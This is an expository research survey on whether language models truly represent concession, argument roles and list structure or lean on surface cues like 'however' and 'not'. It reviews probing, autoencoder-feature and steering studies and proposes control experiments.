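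Their labels are topics such as baseball. A fluent text with many baseball words is nearly always about baseball, but one with many uses of "however" may contain few real concessions, so good results on topics don't carry over to discourse relations.

The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier based only on which words a text contained scored 0.914, while autoencoder features scored 0.695. Most of these concepts can therefore be recognised from vocabulary alone. Wu and Arora took the concepts from autoencoder labels, which they acknowledge are biased towards particular tokens.

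These concepts include contrast. Stanford NLP has published a page of example texts for "conjunctions and transitional phrases that indicate contrast or exception", and another for a nearly identical concept. Neither page gives the method used, but an older project description, copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists the tool that displays the pages among the resources for directions trained on labelled examples. The pages therefore probably show trained directions rather than autoencoder features. They also contain no steered text, so they can't show what strengthening a contrast feature does.

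A direction trained on these texts could capture either the word "however" or the relation it marks, because both appear in each example. In one passage, a bicycle typically has two wheels, "however" there are variations like unicycles. In others, Oktoberfest takes place in Munich, "however" it is not limited to that city, and Pluto is a dwarf planet, "however" it was once classified differently. The concept also specifies conjunctions and phrases, so a judge who followed it literally would reward connectives even if they joined unrelated statements.

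### Steering without connectives

Strengthening a contrast feature while barring contrastive connectives from the output would separate its effect on the relation from its effect on the wording, but nobody appears to have published this experiment. A good feature to test is feature 2589 in layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, whose Neuronpedia label is identical to the name of the first *AxBench* concept.

The model would continue a few hundred openings that raise a clear expectation, such as "It rained all night." At each step, the program would set the probability of every barred token to zero and rescale the others. The list would have to include "but", "however", "although", "yet" and "despite", as well as phrases like "that said" and equivalents in other languages, since Gemma's contrast features promote some of those too. If $B$ is the set of barred tokens, the researchers should also report

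$$b = \sum_{t \in B} p(t)$$

before rescaling. If $b$ is 0.95, the model has to choose from the remaining 5% of its predictions, and an odd continuation may be due to the ban. Steering should therefore be gentle enough to keep $b$ small.

People would then read the continuations without knowing which ones came from steering. They would label each one as concession, contrast, cause, another relation or none, and rate whether the text makes sense. The instructions should define the relations by meaning, without mentioning connectives, unlike the definition of causality that GPT-4o received. If steering produces more concessions at equal fluency, that would mean the feature changes more than the choice of connective.

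The comparison needs several steering strengths and several controls. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) points out that the usual check tests one feature at one strength. The paper describes a feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct whose effect seemed to rise and then fall as the strength increased, but the whole pattern was due to the text breaking down. For a contrast feature, the controls should include random directions of the same size and a feature that clearly detects only the word "but".

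A simpler version needs no judges. The model reads "It rained; the streets are", and the researchers compare the probabilities of "dry" and "wet" with and without steering. They then do the same after "The sun shone all week; the streets are". If $\Delta_{\mathrm{rain}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{sun}}$ are the changes that steering causes in $\log P(\text{dry}) - \log P(\text{wet})$, the effect on the relation is

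$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\mathrm{rain}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{sun}}\right)$$

If a feature makes "dry" more likely regardless of context, it changes both terms equally, so $E = 0$. $E$ is positive when a feature makes the model deny expectations, because "dry" then becomes more likely after rain and "wet" more likely after sun.

The word view could still explain a positive result. Strengthening a feature for "but" just after "It rained;" may give later layers much the same input as a real "but" would. They could then produce a denied expectation, although the word appears nowhere in the text. The patching results for "so" and "yet" make this a serious possibility, because changing the activation at the connective was enough to flip the answer. The controls must therefore include the feature for the word "but". If it raises $E$ as much as the supposed concession feature does, the experiment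 hasn't distinguished them.

Removing a feature avoids this problem. In a text without connectives, a feature that detects only connectives is already at zero, so removing it changes nothing. Researchers could give the model versions of the stories about Mr Brown's glasses that have no connectives, and check whether it still assigns a higher probability to "His wife was surprised" after a concession than after a cause. If removing a feature reduced that difference more than removing other features that are equally active on the stories, the feature would have to carry information about the denied expectation that the model uses.

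Failing to find such a feature would be harder to interpret, because concession may depend on a group of features that can substitute for one another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes three such features. When the researchers suppressed all three strongly, the model wrote grammatical recipes and tyre instructions with placeholders instead of content. The removal test should therefore also cover groups of features that are active together on unmarked concessions, with random groups of the same size for comparison.

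## Claims, evidence and lists of reasons

No word marks a claim as regularly as "but" marks a concession. Compare two short arguments:

> The canteen is badly run. It throws away half its food.

> The canteen is badly run. The company should replace the manager.

In the first argument, "The canteen is badly run" is the claim, and the wasted food is evidence for it. In the second, the same sentence is evidence for a claim about the manager. Its words and position are the same in both, and neither argument has a connective, so readers have to work out which sentence supports the other. If all three sentences appeared together, "The canteen is badly run" could be both a claim and evidence.

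A left-to-right model computes identical activations on the first sentence of both arguments, because the text up to that point is the same. A probe that reads those tokens can't tell the two roles apart. Reversing the order, as in "The company should replace the manager. The canteen is badly run", avoids this problem. The model has already processed the claim when it reaches the evidence, so its activations there could encode the sentence's role.

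Some words correlate with whether a statement is a claim or evidence, although no word determines it. Recommendations with "should" tend to be claims, and statistics tend to be evidence. A system could therefore do well on real arguments without working out which statements support which.

### The word "not" in a comprehension test

The best-known example is from *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), which tested BERT on a task that gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, in which case the reason would support the opposite claim.

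BERT's best run reached 77%, close to the 80% average of people without training in the task. When Niven and Kao trained it on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, it still reached 71%. Restoring only the reason raised its best result to 75%, and restoring only the claim raised it to 73%. They add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues explain the entire 77%. That sum isn't fully convincing, because these are all best runs and the medians don't add up in this way. But the 71% alone shows that most of BERT's success didn't require the claim or the reason.

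The strongest single cue was "not". Let $\xi$ be the share of items in which exactly one warrant contains the word, and $\pi$ the share of those items in which that warrant is right. A system that picks the warrant with "not" and otherwise guesses has an expected accuracy of

$$\xi\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi)$$

Over the whole dataset, $\xi$ is 0.64 and $\pi$ is 0.61, which gives 57%. On the test items, they are 0.77 and 0.52, which gives less than 52%. "Not" by itself therefore explains very little of BERT's test score. BERT relied on the word less than simpler models did, and presumably combined many weaker cues.

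Niven and Kao removed these cues by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer reversed. For example, when the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every pair of warrants now appears twice with opposite answers, so a system that ignores the claim gets exactly half the items right. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

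This is strong evidence that BERT hadn't learned to relate the warrant to the claim. It is weaker evidence that BERT couldn't learn to, because the training set had only 1,210 items and still contained the cues. BERT beat chance when negated claims were included in training, but the paper attributes this to other cues that combine words from the claim and the warrant.

### Markers around the statements

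Writers often mark support and attack with connectives. Suppose one person says that legalising marijuana could increase its use by teenagers, and another says that legalisation would let the government set an age limit. The second statement attacks the first. A writer who put both in one essay would probably join them with "however", although readers can infer the attack without it.

*Dissecting Content and Context in Argumentative Relation Analysis* (Opitz and Frank, 2019) measured how much classifiers depend on such markers. It used 402 student essays in which annotators had marked the statements but generally left out the words that introduce them. In "Therefore, people should not smoke", the marked statement begins at "people". Opitz and Frank could therefore train one version of a classifier on the statements alone, one on the surrounding text alone and one on both. The table gives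 F1 scores averaged over the labels, from 0 to 100.

| What the classifier sees | Support or attack | Support, attack or no link |
|---|---|---|
| Only the statements | 56.3 | 43.4 |
| Only the surrounding text | 70.8 | 59.3 |
| Both | 68.5 | 56.1 |

The classifier did best when its input left out the statements. Attacks make up only 8% of the links in the test essays, so always answering "support" would score 47.8 on the first task. With only the statements as input, the classifier scored less than nine points higher than that.

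Opitz and Frank then replaced the text around each test statement with the text around another, as might happen when a system collects arguments from many documents. The version given only the statements did best on every task, for some labels by more than 50 points.

These classifiers used lists of words, grammatical patterns and averaged word meanings rather than a language model, so they probably captured very little of the statements' meaning. The surrounding text also provided cues other than connectives, such as a statement's position in its paragraph. Still, the result shows how much of the answer a system can get from the surrounding text. A modern language model might infer an attack from the statements' content, but a good score on ordinary essays wouldn't show that it had.

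### From one dataset to another

A model that has learned what an argument is should recognise arguments in a new dataset. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested this with 17 datasets, including presidential debates, medical abstracts and tweets. The models only had to decide whether a sentence was an argument, which is simpler than telling claims from evidence. Feger and colleagues trained each model on one dataset at a time and tested it on all 17. The models were BERT, two related models, and WRAP, which had extra pre-training on arguments.

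On the dataset they were trained on, the best models averaged an F1 of 0.79. When the training and test datasets differed, 97% of the scores were below that average and 62% were below 0.65. Half of the sentences in each sample were arguments, so guessing would score about 0.5. Training on 16 datasets and testing on the remaining one gave somewhat better averages, between 0.63 and 0.66.

These failures could come from shortcuts, but also from differences in how the datasets define an argument. Some count any claim as an argument, while others require evidence or reasoning, so a model could apply one definition perfectly and still fail on a dataset that uses the other.

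To look for shortcuts more directly, Feger and colleagues repeated the experiments after removing function words, discourse markers and punctuation from the texts, which make up about half of a typical sentence. One sentence about public transport became "increase routes people transport easily". Most scores hardly changed. On the student essays that Opitz and Frank had used, the best score fell only from 0.78 to 0.73. In transfer between datasets, the average scores for BERT and its two relatives fell by 0.02 at most, while WRAP's fell by 0.05. The models could evidently recognise many arguments from content words alone.

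Opitz and Frank found that the surrounding text mattered more than the content. The results probably differ because the tasks were different. Content words can show that a sentence is about a controversial subject and is therefore likely to be an argument. They are less useful for deciding whether it supports or attacks another sentence about the same subject, where "however" is a much better cue.

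One dataset does depend on markers, because its creators selected arguments from online debates using "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". The best model scored 0.96 on it, higher than on any other dataset, but no model scored above 0.59 once the markers were removed. Models trained on it never scored above 0.63 on any other dataset. They had learned to treat "but" and "first" as signs of an argument, which helped little on datasets whose annotators had used other criteria.

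### How newer models do

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 without training them on the task. GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether an argument was for or against a thesis 91.9% of the time on text from debate websites. It reached 78.0% on a second collection, which covers eight controversial topics and includes sentences that make no argument. Without training on the task, GPT-5.2 had less opportunity than BERT to learn patterns specific to one dataset, although both collections have been public for years.

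GPT-5.2's accuracy of about 78% on abortion may be an underestimate. One annotator reviewed all 442 of its apparent errors and sided with the model in 87 of them. If all the answers marked correct were right, this would raise its accuracy to about 82%. Pietroń and colleagues stress that this was only a pilot, and that checking the answers marked correct could lower the figure again.

They identify contrast as the most common source of error for the three best models they analysed. About 6,900 errors were in sentences with words like "but", "although" and "despite". We can't tell whether contrast made errors more likely without knowing how many such sentences the models got right. In 63% of these errors, the model found an argument where the annotators had found none, which may have nothing to do with misunderstanding a concession.

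In one example from Pietroń and colleagues, a speaker strongly supports the right to own guns "but" wants something done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classified this as no argument. Pietroń and colleagues think it gave too much weight to the concession. However, following only the first clause should have led it to put the speaker on the wrong side of the debate, and following only what comes after "but" would have given the right answer, so the model evidently applied neither rule.

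These models can also use topic as a shortcut. When gpt-oss-120b misclassified neutral statements about the death penalty as arguments, it labeled them as opposing the death penalty two-thirds of the time. It may have relied on an association between the topic and that side.

Results are weaker on a broader benchmark, *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), which combines 46 tasks from 33 datasets, including telling claims from premises and support from attack. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 of only 0.35 on the argument-mining tasks when given instructions but no examples. Some of these tasks require the exact boundaries of every argumentative passage, which lowers scores even when a model understands the argument. Fine-tuning on other argumentation tasks gave only limited gains. The benchmark includes the warrant task in its original form, so a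 model could still do well on it by using the cues that Niven and Kao found.

Chains of attacking arguments offer a test in which the wording gives less away. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks* is one example of this approach, and its full title is *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025). Suppose a witness makes a statement, a second witness calls the first a liar, a third calls the second a liar, and so on. Nobody attacks the last witness, so that testimony stands. Let $a_k$ be 1 if the testimony of witness $k$ stands and 0 if it falls. Then

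$$a_n = 1, \qquad a_k = 1 - a_{k+1}$$

and the first statement stands only if the number of witnesses, $n$, is odd.

GPT-4o did fairly well on odd chains with up to 25 arguments but poorly on even chains with four or more. It tended to accept the first argument regardless of the attacks, which is correct whenever the number of arguments is odd. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, solved every chain. It must have done more than accept the first argument, though it could have counted the arguments instead of following each attack.

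### Looking for roles inside the model

Better scores don't show how a model identifies a role. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) notes that fine-tuned language models now score highest on standard argument-mining datasets, but it is difficult to trace why they assign a particular relation. Probes or autoencoder features for claims, premises, support or attack could help, but nobody appears to have published any. Miao and Kan's circuits are not a substitute, because their study merged evidence with ordinary reasons.

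In the closest work, *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to distinguish logical appeals, emotional appeals and appeals to credibility. They used about 100 conversations of each kind, all written by GPT-4o, and tested the probes on human conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. In one conversation, the probe's score for credibility was highest at three points where the persuader appealed to credibility.

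The researchers couldn't measure accuracy reliably, because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly on which appeal a message used (0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Instead, they averaged the probe's probabilities at each turn over all conversations and compared the result with the average from GPT-4.1-Nano, a small commercial model. The probe came closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's average than Llama's answers did when they asked it directly.

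Averages can agree even when every individual judgement is wrong. If the reference finds a logical appeal in one conversation and an emotional appeal in another, and the probe gives the opposite answers, the averages are identical and the probe gets a perfect score. The comparison also doesn't show how well a classifier could do from the words alone. Another probe in the study, which predicted whether the listener would be persuaded, suggests that words matter. Its estimate rose after a refusal when the conversation ended with phrases like "Have a nice day!"

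Even a perfect probe for these appeals wouldn't identify argument roles. "The charity has helped a million children" appeals to credibility whether it is the claim in dispute or evidence that someone should donate.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether a model's activations reveal which capabilities a user's request calls for, and compares its probes with classifiers that see only the text. A probe for argument roles would need the same control. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe got every part of the label right in 94.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 83.3% for a classifier based on which words appeared. On 220 requests with misleading words, the probe scored 60.5% and the word classifier 38.6%. The probe's lead roughly doubled, so it had access to something beyond those words. Its accuracy also fell by more than 33 points, so word cues probably helped it on the ordinary requests.

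For argument roles, researchers could collect a few hundred sentences like "The canteen is badly run" and put each one after a sentence that makes it a claim and after another that makes it evidence. They would train a probe on the activation at the end of the second sentence, using some of the collected sentences for training and others for testing. A classifier given only the second sentence would get exactly half of the answers right. A classifier given both sentences might do better, because "should" in the first sentence often means that the second is evidence. The probe would have to beat this classifier by a clear margin, especially on arguments in which one recommendation supports another. For example, in "The company should replace the manager. It should advertise the job this week", the second sentence is the claim.

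### How models count through a list

Lists of reasons often have markers such as "first", "second" and "finally", and researchers have an unusually good understanding of one part of how models continue such sequences. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "first" into "second", "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "A" into "B". They found these heads in several families of models, ranging in size from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

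To identify them, they computed a head's effect from the model's weights. If $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector with which the model first represents token $t$, the head's scores for the next token are

$$\mathbf{s}(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(\mathbf{e}_t)$$

The model's first MLP, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$, processes the token. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head passes on when it attends to that token, and $W_U$ turns the result into a score for each possible next token. A head counts as a successor head if the correct successor scores higher than every other item in its sequence for more than half of the numbers, ordinals, days, months and letters tested.

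The heads rely on a representation of position shared by different sequences. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the first MLP in Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, and found features that correspond to the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "second", "twelve" and "February". When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head's top prediction among the ordinals became "eighth". The same method failed for days and letters, so the features explain only part of what the head does.

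In 64 passages of real text with numbered lists, such as one that continues from "(A)" to "(B)", the head made a larger direct contribution to predicting the correct next marker than any other head did. It also does other things, such as helping to complete acronyms, so its activity isn't a reliable sign that the text contains a list.

These results explain how a model gets from "first" to "second", but not how it distinguishes a list of reasons from a list of steps. The formula for $\mathbf{s}(t)$ depends only on the token, so it gives the same result for "first" whether the word introduces a reason in an argument or a step in a recipe. The autoencoder's features have the same limitation, because Gould and colleagues trained it on single tokens without surrounding text. The mechanism also doesn't account for "finally", which has no fixed position in a sequence.

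Context could still affect when and how strongly the head attends to an earlier marker. After "first", for example, the model could continue a list or complete a phrase like "first time". Other parts of the model probably help determine which it does, and they may also carry information about whether the list items are reasons or steps.

### Reasons or steps

Markers and items can be identical in both kinds of list:

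> The cook is overworked. First, he washes every plate by hand. Second, he writes out the menu.

> The cook has a morning routine. First, he washes every plate by hand. Second, he writes out the menu.

In the first version, the two tasks are reasons to believe the cook is overworked, and he could do them in either order. In the second, they are steps, and he washes the plates before he writes the menu. A feature that detects ordinals, or the structure of a numbered list, should be equally active at "Second" in both versions. A feature for lists of reasons should be more active in the first version, across many different openings. Otherwise, it might only be responding to the earlier word "overworked".

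The order of the items also allows a test of the model's behaviour. Suppose each text continues with "The plates are clean before he starts on the menu." This fits the routine above but contradicts a routine in which he writes the menu first. In a list of reasons, swapping the items should matter much less. Let $\ell$ be the log-probability of the continuation, $S$ a list of steps and $R$ a list of reasons, with the subscript 12 for plates first and 21 for menu first. The measure is

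$$O = \big[\ell(S_{12}) - \ell(S_{21})\big] - \big[\ell(R_{12}) - \ell(R_{21})\big]$$

If the model simply gives the continuation a higher probability whenever "plates" comes earlier in the text, both brackets increase equally and $O$ stays at zero. A consistently positive $O$ over a few hundred such lists would mean that the model treats order as more binding for steps than for reasons. Testing the same lists without "first" and "second" would show whether this difference depends on those markers, as in the four-case test for connectives.

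Researchers could then replace the successor head's output with its average and repeat the test. This should make "Third" less likely after both lists. If the head only counts, $O$ should stay about the same, and whatever separates reasons from steps must be elsewhere in the model.
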